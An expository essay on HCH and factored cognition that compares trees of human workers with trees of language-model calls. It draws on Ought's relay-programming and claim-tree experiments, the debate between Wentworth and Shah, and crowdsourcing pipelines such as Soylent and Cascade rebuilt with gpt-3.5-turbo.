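# Language models and humans as the basic workers in HCH: what results from one show about the other

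## HCH, its nodes and the question of transfer

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is an idealised process for answering questions. A copy of one human receives a question and may pass parts of it to other copies of the same human, who may divide their parts in the same way. The copies form a tree with the original question at the top. Nobody can build the ideal version because it needs perfect copies of a person, with no limit on their number. AI safety researchers care about HCH as a target for training. If the tree answers better than the person could alone, and still answers as that person would want, a machine that behaves like the tree might do the same.

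Small, imperfect versions of the tree exist. People do the work in some of them, and language models (programs such as GPT or Claude that produce text in reply to text) do it in most of the recent ones. Readers often take results from the model-run trees as evidence about human overseers, the people who would have to supervise an AI whose work none of them could check alone. A result transfers if it also holds for a different kind of worker from the one that produced it. Transfer from models to people needs an argument, because the two differ in ways that directly affect how well a tree of them performs.

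### The original definition

The definition comes from the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who first posted it in January 2016. *Humans Consulting HCH*, his post on the forum LessWrong (paulfchristiano, 2018), describes an imaginary man called Hugh who owns a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on.

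This definition is circular, and commenters under the post questioned it. One asked how the recursion ends, since if the real Hugh responds to a question by asking the machine, so does every copy. Another, Vaniver, replied that it depends on Hugh's strategy. If Hugh passes each question on unchanged, the tree is infinitely deep and no copy does any work. If he answers whatever he can and splits the rest into smaller questions, the splitting eventually stops and the copies pass their answers back up the tree. A third commenter, cousin_it, pointed out that more than one machine might satisfy the definition, including one whose reply brainwashes each reader into giving the same reply. Christiano agreed that when the recursion doesn't end, specifying the human does not determine the process, and that somebody would have to rule out the bad solutions.

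The same commenter then asked what a finite tree could do if it had ten levels and each person had one day to think and could ask ten subquestions. Counting the top question as the first level, that is about 1.1 billion person-days, or three million years of work. Christiano guessed that this was roughly enough to get from no calculus to general relativity, at least if the workers could also pass around references to stored material, and added that most people were less optimistic. The reply was that one day isn't enough to become fluent in calculus. The disagreement was about whether a billion people working for one day each could accomplish anything together, not about the amount of labour.

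### One question through two levels

Take an everyday case, with invented prices. A family of four asks whether it is cheaper to drive or to take the train to a wedding 300 kilometres away. Each worker in the tree is a base node, and each use of a base node on one subtask is a call. The top node asks two subquestions:

- What does it cost to drive 600 kilometres in a car that burns 7 litres per 100 kilometres, with two nights' parking?
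- What do four return train tickets cost?

The node with the driving question asks one copy for the price of a litre of petrol (€1.80) and another for the price of a night's parking (€25). It calculates the cost of 42 litres and two nights, and returns €125.60. The node with the train question asks one copy for the return fare, gets €40, and returns €160. The top node compares the totals and tells the family to drive.

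The tree made six calls at a recursion depth of two, meaning two levels of subquestions below the original. None of the nodes below the top was given information about the wedding. Decomposition means splitting a task into subtasks that a worker can do without seeing the whole, and here it gave the wrong answer. The train actually costs €120 because two of the travellers are children, who pay half fare. Every lower node answered its own question correctly, but the top node had information about the children and left it out of the subquestion.

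### Weak and strong HCH

The nodes in that example exchange only questions and answers, which makes the tree a case of weak HCH. In strong HCH they may also send each other messages and use shared memory. The train node could have written back to ask who the four travellers were. (In his later writing Christiano mostly means the strong version when he says plain "HCH".)

Shared memory matters because a worker can only be given a limited amount of text at once. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, by Ought, a research organisation that later ran such trees with human participants, gives the example of sorting a list of a million items, which would be too long to pass to the first worker. Ought's solution is the pointer, a short label that stands for a piece of text. A worker can open the pointer to read the text, or pass the pointer on unopened.

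*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* measures the gap formally by replacing the human with an idealised worker who reliably solves any problem in P, that is, any problem a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's length. Copies of this worker can simulate a computer together. Each copy reads a description of the computer's current state, carries out one step, and passes the new description to the next copy. In weak HCH, the computer's whole memory has to fit into the text of the question, which limits this strategy to problems in PSPACE, those solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. With pointers, each worker handles only the part of memory about to change, so the tree can answer any question that a computer could answer with no limit on time or memory.

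*Weak HCH accesses EXP* later narrowed the gap by raising the result for the weak version from PSPACE to EXP, the problems solvable in exponential time. Roughly, instead of passing the memory along, the copies ask separate small questions about single moments and single cells of the computation. The repeated questions can replace the memory, but they require a great many calls.

These results are not estimates of what a tree of people could do. One commenter under the first post objected that people can solve small instances of problems that are hard in theory, but can't multiply a trillion numbers, which is easy in theory. Complexity classes describe how difficulty grows with problem size, but a person has limited time and attention. The proofs also assume that every worker carries out every step correctly, which neither people nor models do.

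### Factored cognition and iterated amplification

The broader idea behind HCH is called factored cognition. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces it with a thought experiment. It starts with the questions a person could answer in 15 minutes at a computer, then lets that person delegate up to 100 tasks during those minutes to copies of themselves. Each copy also has 15 minutes, but runs so fast that its answer appears at once. Each copy then gets 100 assistants too, and so on. Factored cognition covers any scheme that builds one large piece of reasoning from many small, mostly independent tasks, and HCH is the case with no limit on the number of calls. Ought's interest was partly practical, because if people deliberate in small recorded steps, a machine can learn to imitate the steps. By September 2022, Ought had published a *Factored Cognition* primer that teaches programmers to write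 "recipes" for breaking tasks into pieces that language models carry out.

Iterated amplification is a training method that aims to approximate HCH without building the full tree. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), a human H works with several copies of a model X. H breaks a question into subquestions, the copies of X answer them, and H combines the subanswers into a final answer, which X is then trained to produce directly. At first X's replies are useless, so X learns only what H can answer alone. After that, H with several copies of X can do a little more than X by itself, which gives X something new to imitate. If all goes well, the finished model approximates an "exponentially large team of copies of H". To reduce the human's work, a second model H′ learns to predict H's subquestions and final answers, and takes over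 H's role in generating the training data.

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, notes that imitation of this kind reaches HCH only in the limit of infinite training data, model size and training time. Even a perfect imitation would be useful only if trees of humans can solve the problems that matter. If some of those problems need a flash of insight that dividing up the work cannot reproduce, the method fails on them. Hubinger adds that it is enough if the people who supply the training data, who may have had a lot of practice, can always split a task that is too hard for them into easier ones, even if people in general cannot.

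In the 2018 experiments, a hand-written algorithm rather than a person played the part of H on five toy tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. Christiano and colleagues say the results don't show whether humans can decompose interesting real-world tasks. The experiments do show that the training loop can work. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 decompositions per task, while ordinary training on correct answers needed tens of millions of examples. Accuracy fell slightly with each extra level of depth, because a correct answer at one level depends on several correct answers at the level below.

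### Three workers that are easy to confuse

In discussions of HCH, "human" can mean either a live human node, which is a real person doing a node's work in an experiment, or an imitated human node, which is the perfect imitation of one particular person that the definition of HCH calls for. A language-model node is a language model prompted or trained to do the same work.

A live human is a worse stand-in for the imitated human than one might expect. In the ideal, time stops for a worker who has asked a subquestion and starts again when the answer arrives, but real people go on thinking while they wait. Ought considered pausing the clock during the wait, but that gives people extra time to think, which defeats the purpose of the time limit. It also considered bringing in a fresh person each time a subanswer comes back, which loses whatever the first person didn't write down. A third option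 was to make each worker specify in advance a simple program for combining the answers. Ought preferred using a fresh person with notes, so one node in such an experiment may be several people reading each other's notes. An experimenter also can't save a person's state of mind and resume from it twice, as follow-up messages in strong HCH require.

A language model has none of these problems. It does nothing between calls, and an experimenter can restart it from the same text as often as needed. In this respect, it is more like the imitated human than any live participant is.

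But a language model is not an imitation of Hugh. In his original post, Christiano does define a variant of HCH in which a prediction algorithm guesses what a human would say after consulting the tree, and he observes that such a tree can be no more capable than the predictor. Most experiments with language-model nodes, however, ask the model for a good answer, not for a specific person's answer. In iterated amplification, the human's way of combining subanswers also supplies the goal, including the value judgments about what counts as a good answer. So a tree with models in every position may reveal a lot about capability but leave open whether a tree of humans would stay faithful to anyone's wishes.

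Models also struggle with different tasks than humans do. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open language models, used decomposition to help GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, solve toy arithmetic tasks that it could not otherwise solve. The group offered this as preliminary evidence for factored cognition in real models, but noted that GPT-3's weakness at arithmetic might come from how its input format splits text into fragments. An adult with a pencil doesn't have that weakness, so the result is little evidence about whether decomposition would help humans.

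Five differences between the workers seem likely to decide which results transfer:

- Live humans remember earlier tasks, and may improve or get bored. An imitated human starts every call in the same state, and a language model starts from its training plus whatever text the experimenter supplies.
- A person's call costs minutes of paid time (15 minutes in Ought's standard setup), while a model's call usually takes seconds. Experimenters can therefore run model trees of a size that nobody would pay people to attempt.
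- Errors multiply with the number of calls. If the per-step success rate p, the chance that one call returns the correct answer, is 0.95, and any single independent error spoils the result, the six-call wedding tree succeeds about 74% of the time. Asking again helps less when errors are correlated, meaning that different calls or workers tend to go wrong on the same questions.
- A language model has a fixed maximum length of input, and a person has a limit on how much they can read and keep in mind before the time is up. These limits need not bite on the same tasks, or produce the same mistakes.
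- Some questions may push a node into bad behaviour. *Towards formalizing universality* expects this of humans who face arbitrarily complex inputs, and proposes restricting what each one sees, with the warning that a team might still misbehave in odd cases even if its members are individually sheltered. The inputs that derail a model may be quite different ones.

### What a base-capability threshold is

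The disagreement over calculus and general relativity was about a base-capability threshold, the level of ability nodes need before adding calls or depth improves the tree's answers. Iterated amplification needs its workers to be above such a threshold at every stage of training. Christiano and colleagues stress that this requirement is modest, because the collaboration can be very inefficient as long as it helps at all. It would be enough for ten copies together to do 10% better than one. As a reason to expect this, they cite human organisations, which often outperform individuals.

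Majority voting gives a simple example of a threshold. Suppose three workers answer the same yes-or-no question and we take the majority answer. If each is right with probability p, independently of the others, the majority is right with probability 3p² − 2p³. The threshold is p = 0.5. Extra workers improve the result when p = 0.6, which gives 0.648, but worsen it when p = 0.4, which gives 0.352.

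The claim that a threshold exists is separate from claims about its level and what sets it. In the voting case, the threshold is one half only because there are two possible answers and the workers err independently. With five possible answers and wrong votes spread evenly over the four wrong ones, a large enough group can pick the right answer even if each member is right only 30% of the time. If all the workers make identical mistakes, three are exactly as accurate as one and there is no threshold. Trees that split questions are more complicated than votes because the nodes also have to write good subquestions, and nobody in the wedding example failed at arithmetic. The threshold there might depend on time per call, training in decomposition, or skill at noticing what a subquestion leaves out.

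An experiment on language models can show that a threshold exists for trees of a given design. Researchers will usually report its location as a model size, which people don't have, or as a benchmark score. To apply the result to human overseers, they need to know something about what sets the threshold. If it depends on p on the individual subtasks and how far errors coincide, they can measure both in people and reuse the result. But if it depends on something like GPT-3's trouble with digits, the result doesn't help locate the human threshold.

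## People solving problems in small pieces: Ought's experiments

Learning what sets a threshold in people requires experiments in which people act as the nodes. Ought ran such experiments between 2018 and early 2020, first with programmers who took turns working on one problem and later with readers who each judged one step of an argument.

### Ten minutes each on a programming problem

From September to November 2018, volunteers programmed in relay. The first player received a problem from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that need both an idea and a working program. That player had ten minutes to write notes in a shared document and code in a shared editor. Then a second player continued the notes and code for ten minutes, and so on until somebody computed the right answer, which the website checks automatically. One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes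 per problem.

The relay is a chain rather than a tree. Nobody had to write subquestions, and every player could see the original problem and everything earlier players had left. Ought (2018) used this looser format to find out how people would choose to divide the work. The relay still tests whether a person with a few minutes can usefully add to work that is too big to take in, which HCH depends on.

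In all, 103 programmers volunteered. They began 40 problems, spent 48 hours on them and solved four. (Ought's count at the end of 2018 was slightly lower, with 98 users, 281 turns and 47 hours.) Each problem got an average of only about seven turns, or 70 minutes, which is within the range that one person would have needed alone, and 15 of the problems got fewer than five turns. The score therefore shows that dividing the work made the problems harder to solve, but it is little evidence of how much harder.

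Some chains went well. Players solved a problem called Prize Strings in three turns, each building quickly on the last one's work. On another problem, the answer after 13 turns was off by only 0.00000001.

In other chains, players used up their turns reading. One player later recalled opening a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried, with no clear next step. In a few cases, this player needed the full ten minutes to read the problem and the notes. At 250 words a minute, ten pages of 300 words each take 12 minutes to read. The problem gets worse as a chain gets longer, because each player adds notes, which leaves the next player with more to read and less time to work. Once the reading takes ten minutes, adding players doesn't help unless some of them spend their turns shortening the notes. Players began to deal with this by labelling notes so that others could skip them,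 and on one problem they spent several rounds tidying the document and writing out next steps.

The same player made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained task. One problem needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, which a programmer can write in ten minutes without knowing what it is for. HCH needs this kind of decomposition. But somebody earlier in the chain had to understand the whole problem well enough to see that the test would help.

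### A bug that 41 players missed

The longest chain had 41 players, who worked on Project Euler's *Step Numbers*. In a step number, neighbouring digits always differ by one, as in 45656. The task is to count the step numbers below 10⁴⁰ that contain every digit from 0 to 9. One way is to build the numbers digit by digit and keep a row of ten yes-or-no entries that record which digits have appeared so far. One line of the players' program wrongly marked the first digit as not having appeared, a mistake that makes a program miss every number whose first digit never comes up again. The bug was still there when the last player finished, and it probably kept the chain from getting the right answer.

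Finding such a bug by reading requires understanding both the problem and the code, which takes longer than a player's ten minutes. A small test would have exposed it. Only one ten-digit number qualifies, 9876543210, because a number that uses each digit once in steps of one has to count straight up or down, and counting up would put the zero first. So for numbers below 10¹⁰ a correct program returns 1, and a program with this bug returns 0. A player who had never seen the code could have run that test, if someone had thought to ask for it. Ought lists writing tests for subproblems among the strategies that seemed to help. The bug therefore looks more like a result of people with little practice dividing the work than proof that the work could not be divided.

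Several other things make the cause of the failures unclear. Skill varied a lot, and some players could not have solved these problems even with unlimited time. Players inherited code from strangers and could not tell whether it was sound. They also needed a few turns to learn that the chain does better when each person makes a small contribution and leaves things tidy than when everyone tries to get as far as possible. Nobody ran a careful comparison with the same people working alone, so it is safe to conclude only that a relay of beginners is probably less efficient than one person.

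### From writing answers to judging them

In late 2018 Ought also ran real trees, in seven one-hour online sessions with seven to ten participants each. Most of the questions were reading-comprehension exercises from the SAT, the American college admission test, and in most sessions participants had about 90 seconds per node. Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took the group at least one to two hours when divided up, roughly twelve times as long. If the same slowdown applied to programming, a 45-minute Project Euler problem would need nine hours, or 54 relay turns, which is more than any chain got.

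The 90-second limit made people frantic, and Ought came to prefer limiting how much text a node could read and write, for instance to 400 characters. This matters for transferring results between people and language models, because a character limit keeps the same information from both, while a time limit affects them quite differently.

In March 2019 the participants switched from composing answers to judging them. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons for the change, including that composing an answer to any interesting question took an extremely large tree. Judging is often easier, just as checking a finished sudoku is easier than solving one. In the new format, two experts who had read a whole text each gave an answer, one honestly and the other trying to deceive. A judge who could read at most 650 characters had to choose between them. The judge could ask up to six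 questions, and each question started another such contest with a different judge.

These trees grew large too. In one, 22 people worked through 195 assignments over more than two months without reaching an answer. Ought had also hoped that good strategies would emerge as people tried to win, but they mostly didn't. Even skilled participants sometimes misread a question or a passage, and one mistake could let the dishonest expert win. Ought's next experiment used small trees of a fixed shape and gave every step to several people.

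### Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought published this experiment in January 2020. Each trial used a randomly chosen film review by Roger Ebert, and the "experts" were people who had read the whole review. The first expert wrote a true or false claim about the review, with at least 90% confidence about which it was, then built a claim tree to support it. At depth 2, the tree consists of the main claim, several subclaims, and short quotations from the review supporting each subclaim. A second expert added rebuttals, which also had to be quotations.

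Each judge saw a single step, without the review or the other steps. Some judges saw the main claim and its subclaims and estimated how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely the subclaim was given those quotations. For comparison, Ought tested depth-1 trees, where the quotations support the main claim directly, and depth-0 trees, which contain the claim with no evidence.

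The analysis covers 49 trees, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones. Judges made 2,722 judgments across the three depths. The depth-2 trees had 207 steps in total, with an average of 7.5 judgments per step.

Ought combined the judgments with a weakest-link rule, under which a tree counts as true only if every step passes. The rationale is that an argument for a false claim has to go wrong somewhere, so judges only need to find one bad step. But each extra step gives judges another chance to reject a sound argument by mistake. If they wrongly reject one sound step in ten, independently, a true tree with four steps passes only 66% of the time.

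Two settings decide whether a step passes. One is a percentile, which picks out a single number from the judges' ranked estimates, and the other is a threshold which that number has to exceed. Suppose four judges put a step at 30%, 60%, 80% and 90% (invented figures):

- With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, the number is 52.5% and the step passes.
- With the 50th percentile and a threshold of 75%, the number is 70% and the step fails.
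- With the 1st percentile and a threshold of 29%, the number is 30.9% and the step passes. If the most doubtful judge had said 25% instead of 30%, it would have failed.

A very low percentile comes close to giving every judge a veto. Ought's best setting for depth 2 used the 1st percentile and a threshold of 23%. A depth-2 tree received about 32 judgments, and under this setting one clearly sceptical judgment was usually enough to reject it.

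With that setting, judges passed 10 of the 24 true trees and 1 of the 25 false ones. Precision, the share of passed trees that were true, was 0.91. Recall, the share of true trees that passed, was 0.42. Accuracy, the share of all trees that the procedure classified correctly, was 0.69. Calling every tree false would have given an accuracy of 0.51.

Ought chose the settings after seeing the data. For each depth, it looked for the pair that gave the highest recall while keeping precision above 0.8. Accuracy falls quickly under other settings:

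| Tree | Percentile | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 0, best fit | 72 | 59% | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Depth 1, best fit | 30 | 69% | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| Depth 2, best fit | 1 | 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Depth 2 | 1 | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| Depth 2 | 25 | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Depth 2 | 50 | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

The depth-0 row gives an idea of how much the fitting can do by itself. Those judges had no evidence, and when they had to guess true or false, they were right on only 20 of 51 claims. Fitting the settings still produced perfect precision on the two trees that passed. The depth-2 precision of 0.91 is based on 11 trees, and one more false tree passing would have lowered it to 0.83.

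The judgments distinguish true trees from false ones to some extent. At the 25th percentile, nine of the false trees had a step below 25%, compared with one of the true trees. But the results don't show that depth 2 is better than depth 1, which is the comparison that matters for a base-capability threshold. The improvement from depth 0 to depth 1 comes from showing people evidence, which would help anyone. We still don't know whether people get better answers when a tree divides the evidence further. Even the small difference in the table may overstate the advantage of depth 2, because some of its judges could read up to 600 characters, while the depth-1 judges could read only 400.

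### The activists who were not in high school

One false claim, simplified, was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The expert supported it with two quotations from the review, one calling the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and the other describing "a movie about slumming brats".

A judge who sees only these words will probably believe the claim, since "kids" and "brats" suggest teenagers. The reviewer was being rude about immature people in their twenties. Anyone who reads the whole review can work this out, partly because one of the group is a college graduate. But the clues are scattered over a text of perhaps 5,000 characters, and the second expert could quote only about 200 characters in rebuttal. Quoting a line about the graduate wouldn't show how old the others were, and the expert wasn't allowed to explain what the clues imply together.

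Ought describes such cases with two probabilities. Let S be the claim, q the quotation and t the full text. Then P(S | q) is above 0.6, but P(S | q, t) is below 0.1. A judge who says 60% is making a reasonable estimate given q. With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, a panel of perfect judges of any size would pass this step. Raising the per-step success rate wouldn't fix this, since the error happened when someone chose what the judge would see. The wedding example failed in the same way, because the lower nodes never learned that two of the travellers were children.

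In a different false tree, the judges missed a gap that better judges might have caught. Its main claim was that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the film made political statements and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. There was no subclaim that the politics excited the reviewer, who in fact cared about the film's artistic treatment of history. This gap was visible in the text the judges had in front of them. The rebuttal couldn't point it out, because no quotation from the review states that a subclaim is missing.

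Ought looked for causes in all nine false trees that passed with the 25th percentile and a 50% threshold. In eight, judges had overlooked missing evidence. Eight had steps that were too complicated, and three had ambiguous or figurative quotations that were hard to rebut. These categories overlap, so not every failure can be traced to a single cause, but more careful judges would probably have caught several of these trees.

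Twelve true trees also failed at the same setting. Mistakes by the experts who built the trees contributed to eight of those failures, and in six the evidence was indirect. For example, one review praised a film by describing its heroine's miseries for a paragraph, without ever saying that the film is good. The whole paragraph is clearly favourable, but an expert who can quote only a few short pieces of it loses most of that effect.

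### Which limits belong to people

Reading speed is the clearest case of a human limit. A language model can take in ten pages of notes in seconds, so the relay's main bottleneck is little guide to how a chain of models would do. We can still learn something from it about human overseers, who will have to read whatever the system gives them. The experimenters imposed the limit on quotations, however, and a model that receives the same 200 characters is missing the same context. Giving it the full review would solve the problem for film reviews, but the short quotations stand in for cases where the full material is too much for any single node.

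Lack of practice is also mostly a problem with human workers. Relay players were still learning how to hand over their work, whereas in ideal HCH one could train a person first and then copy the trained person everywhere. Memory also caused trouble, because many judges in the claim-tree experiment worked on several steps of the same tree. Ought had to ask them whether they had picked up context from another step and discard their judgments if they had. A model call that starts from a fresh prompt doesn't have this problem.

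It is harder to say what the judges' disagreement shows about HCH. Judges gave widely different estimates for the same step, and on most steps the average was above 50% even when the claim was false. In HCH all the nodes are copies of one person, so differences between people would disappear. But that could also hurt accuracy, because the best setting for depth 2 worked by letting one sceptic overrule everyone else, and copies of a credulous judge would include no sceptic. Some of the disagreement may also come from the task, since Ought suspected that its instructions weren't clear enough. A model given an unclear question might answer it consistently and still be wrong.

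Someone still has to decide how to split a question and what to pass on. In the relay, a player had to see that a prime test would help, and in the claim trees, someone had to find a short passage that carried the meaning of a long one. Faster reading makes splitting easier, because a node that can absorb the whole problem is better placed to divide it. It doesn't help with choosing what to pass on if the node below still receives only the short passage.

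### What Ought concluded, and a harsher reading

Ought did not claim that either experiment settled whether factored cognition works. At the end of 2018, it called its experiments exploratory, meant to improve its methods, and said only that factored cognition seemed neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard. The claim-tree report lists many of its own flaws. The people who wrote the claims also wrote the trees, worked for Ought, knew the purpose of the experiment, and had instructions to choose claims that suited depth-2 trees. Several of these flaws would make the results look better than they should.

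In 2022, Ought gave a more general reason for caution, which was that choosing the right task had been about as hard as choosing the right way to divide it. When an experiment failed, it was hard to tell whether the method didn't work or a simpler task would have been a fairer test. The findings "seemed brittle" and depended heavily on assumptions about the task. By then Ought was building Elicit, a research assistant that uses language models for small steps of reasoning, partly because a real product made it clearer which tasks were worth studying.

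The alignment researcher John Wentworth drew a much more pessimistic conclusion the same year, in a post he described as a deliberately one-sided rant. He had heard from a relay participant that the shared document was mostly useless and that people kept repeating each other's work. Eventually one person, supposedly often the same one, would ignore the document and solve the whole problem in a single turn. Wentworth found this predictable because, he says, anyone who has worked at a company with more than a dozen people knows that humans are bad at dividing up intellectual work. For example, a business owner who knows what the business needs can write a contract with a lawyer who knows the law, but an owner who was also an expert in contracts would usually write a better one. He adds that people have failed to solve this problem despite having had centuries and plenty of money to do so.

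The participant's account fits the reading-time problem, but it can't fully explain the relay, since the players on Prize Strings did build on each other's work. Wentworth's argument from companies is stronger because it doesn't depend on a few dozen hours of volunteers' time. One commenter objected that companies with many employees clearly achieve things that individuals can't. Wentworth replied that a hundred people also have a hundred times as many hours. HCH needs groups to achieve such things even when nobody is allowed to do a large share of the thinking. He added that some problems divide well, as assembly lines show, but the approach fails if solving alignment involves even one subproblem that people can't divide without losing something crucial.

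Wei Dai, another commenter, questioned whether evidence from companies transfers to HCH at all. He argued that employees have different interests and are expensive, so companies have to economise on coordination, whereas copies of one person would share their goals and HCH can include as many coordinators as needed. Wentworth answered that he had worked at startups of about 20 people who mostly wanted the same thing, and they still had plenty of coordination problems. This seems to me the weaker part of his case, since those employees were still different people who had to be paid.

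Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who is more hopeful about these methods, had predicted the relay's difficulties before anyone played it. He expected a problem that might take one person five hours to take more than fifty times as long, or over 250 hours. That is about five times as long as all the relay players together spent on all 40 problems. He thought a 45-minute problem much more feasible. He also suspected, without much confidence, that the players would have done significantly better if they had agreed on a protocol in advance. In a human organisation, the work of teaching everyone a protocol grows with the number of people. When every node is the same model, somebody has to work out the protocol only once, so a tree of models could use a far more elaborate one.

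Wentworth accepted this last point. But he replied that if a better protocol is what would make HCH work where companies struggle, proposals should give the protocol a more central place, and testing it on humans should be a high priority.

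## The same pipelines run by people and by models

Wentworth wanted somebody to test protocols for dividing up work, which crowdsourcing researchers had been doing for more than a decade. Their protocols, called crowdsourcing pipelines, split a large job into small tasks that a worker can finish in seconds or minutes. The researchers hire workers through sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and pay them per task. Once language models could follow instructions reliably enough, several groups put models into the same pipelines. Their studies come closer to a direct test of transfer than Ought's did, because the decomposition stays roughly the same while the worker changes.

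HCH requires workers to write their own subquestions, but in most of these pipelines the designer decides in advance how to split the job. A pipeline can therefore succeed even if its workers would be very bad at writing subquestions.

### How a crowd shortens a paragraph

One of the best-known pipelines comes from *Soylent* (Bernstein, Little and colleagues, 2010), which describes a word processor that sends editing jobs to a crowd. Soylent shortens a text in three steps, called find, fix and verify. An invented example of a sentence it might shorten is "Due to the fact that it was raining heavily, the organisers called off the match."

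- **Find.** Several workers mark phrases that could be shorter. A phrase goes forward only if at least two of them mark it. Two workers mark "due to the fact that", but only one marks "heavily", so "heavily" stays.
- **Fix.** Other workers rewrite the marked phrase. They suggest "because", "since" and "if".
- **Verify.** A further group votes out any rewrite that is ungrammatical or changes the meaning. "If" changes the meaning, so it goes.

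The surviving edits can be combined in different ways, and the user moves a slider to choose how short the text should be.

The design deals with faults typical of people doing piecework. Some do as little as they can get away with, while others make needless changes to show effort. A lazy worker in the fix step can't pick the easiest phrase, because other people have already chosen the phrases. An over-eager worker in the find step has no effect unless somebody else agrees. No single worker has to be reliable, provided the bad ones don't all make the same mistake.

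Crowds have also built taxonomies, which are trees of categories, such as "furniture" with "chairs" below it. Building one normally requires someone to have an overview of all the items, but *Cascade* (Chilton, Little and colleagues, 2013) built them from the work of people who spent as little as 20 seconds each. According to a follow-up study, *Crowdsourcing Multi-Label Classification for Taxonomy Creation*, Cascade's taxonomies approached the quality of experts' taxonomies but took much more labour. The follow-up redesigned the step that took the most labour and cut the labour for that step by more than 90%.

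This is some evidence against Wentworth's pessimism, since people who saw only a fraction of the data produced a coherent whole. It also supports Shah's guess that a better protocol could make a large difference. But researchers who understood the whole problem designed the protocol, and the workers had no part in designing it.

### Rebuilding three pipelines with a model

*Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Lam and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 107 papers, 68 about crowdsourcing and 39 about chains of model calls. The two groups of designers used largely the same building blocks, but nine of the model papers used only a straight sequence of steps, compared with one of the crowd papers. Designers of crowd pipelines more often gave the same task to several workers or let workers talk to each other.

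Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then rebuilt three crowd pipelines, Soylent, Cascade and Mechanical Novel, with gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. In Mechanical Novel, a crowd drafts a short story, then suggests changes, votes on them and rewrites scenes over several rounds. The team mainly compared the rebuilt pipelines with giving the same model the whole job in a single prompt. They didn't hire new crowds for the pipelines, so most of the comparison with people relies on figures from the original papers.

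All three pipelines needed changes, and the most general change was to make the tasks smaller. In Cascade, each human worker had received eight items and had to give eight categories. The model tended to look for categories that covered several items, so the new version gave it one item per call. Soylent's human fixers could edit, merge or delete phrases as they saw fit, but the model did better when each operation was a separate call.

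| Pipeline | Crowd version | Model version | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soylent | 158–362 workers, 44–489 minutes | 127 calls, under 2 minutes | 9 seconds |
| Cascade | 1,760 tasks per round, 43 hours for three lists | 18,898 calls, 44 minutes | 24 seconds |
| Mechanical Novel | not reported | 2,398 calls, 24 minutes | 22 seconds |

The figures for the model are averages, and the crowd in Cascade sorted different lists from the model's. Even so, the table shows how much changing the worker can change the tree. At 20 seconds per task, a crowd would need 105 hours of paid work for 18,898 tasks. Nobody would design a pipeline for people that way, but the model takes only 44 minutes. So the experiment doesn't hold the decomposition completely fixed. It shows that the model could do a finer-grained version of each job, and that this model handled some of the original, human-sized tasks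 worse than the crowd apparently had.

For Soylent, the team could compare the outputs directly because it had the crowd's shortened versions of five texts. The crowd had made 42 edits to phrases and 12 to whole sentences. The model made 12 edits to phrases and 36 to whole sentences, so it cut more coarsely even though its tasks were smaller. Only the crowd introduced grammatical errors, but both left abrupt transitions, as one would expect when different workers edit neighbouring sentences without seeing each other's changes. The grammatical errors depended on the worker, but the abrupt transitions look like a result of the decomposition itself, so they seem more likely to carry over between people and models.

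In the taxonomy task, most of the pipeline's advantage in accuracy came from bookkeeping. When the model had to build a taxonomy in one go, 84% of its attempts left out at least one item, and 129 attempts contained 51 invented items in total. The pipeline didn't leave out or invent any items, because a program fed them to the model one at a time and kept track of them. The two methods were about equally good at avoiding other mistakes, such as putting an item in the wrong category, though the pipeline produced a more detailed tree. A person with a checklist wouldn't gain as much from this bookkeeping.

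### Getting variety out of one model

A designer who asks ten people for ideas gets varied answers because the people differ, but the model needed specific prompting to produce variety. In the first trials of Mechanical Novel with a model, the suggestions were generic ("Add more detail to the story") and changed little between rounds. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried listing the earlier suggestions in the prompt and telling the model to avoid them, but the new suggestions seemed to resemble the old ones even more.

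What worked was to let the model make suggestions freely and then filter them. Separate calls checked that a suggestion didn't repeat an earlier one or match two stock examples of generic advice, that the story didn't already include it, and that it was worded as a suggestion and not as new text for the story. Of 100 suggestions, 57 passed. The 100 covered ten types of change, from plot twists to moral lessons. The single-prompt version produced 50 suggestions of five types, half of them new plot events. (Some of that difference may simply come from having twice as many suggestions.)

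The team asked 200 crowdworkers to choose between stories from the pipeline and stories from a single prompt. The pipeline won on originality by 137 votes to 63. It also led overall by 112 to 88, but a gap at least that large would occur about one time in ten if the voters had no preference. The single-prompt stories were slightly ahead on plot and coherence, by margins too small to mean much.

Although HCH imitates a human, it resembles models more than crowds in this respect, because ten copies of one person, given the same question, have no reason to produce ten different ideas. Anyone designing a tree of copies would probably have to vary the questions or filter out repeats, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues did. A crowd is therefore a poor guide to how much variety HCH would have.

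Variety affects accuracy too. Soylent's rule that two workers must mark a phrase works because people who agree independently are probably right. Two calls to one model may agree because they share a mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues consider it unclear how well one model's consistency indicates correctness, compared with consistency across varied prompts or different models.

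### A model checking its own work

The verify step gave the most trouble. In the original Soylent, workers checked each rewrite for grammar and for changes of meaning. The model's rewrites were nearly always fluent, so the grammar check mattered less. Checking meaning mattered as much as before, but the model was bad at it. The model also marked phrases that weren't in the text, altered direct quotations, and offered "shortened" versions longer than the original, all mistakes that the crowd version hadn't needed safeguards against.

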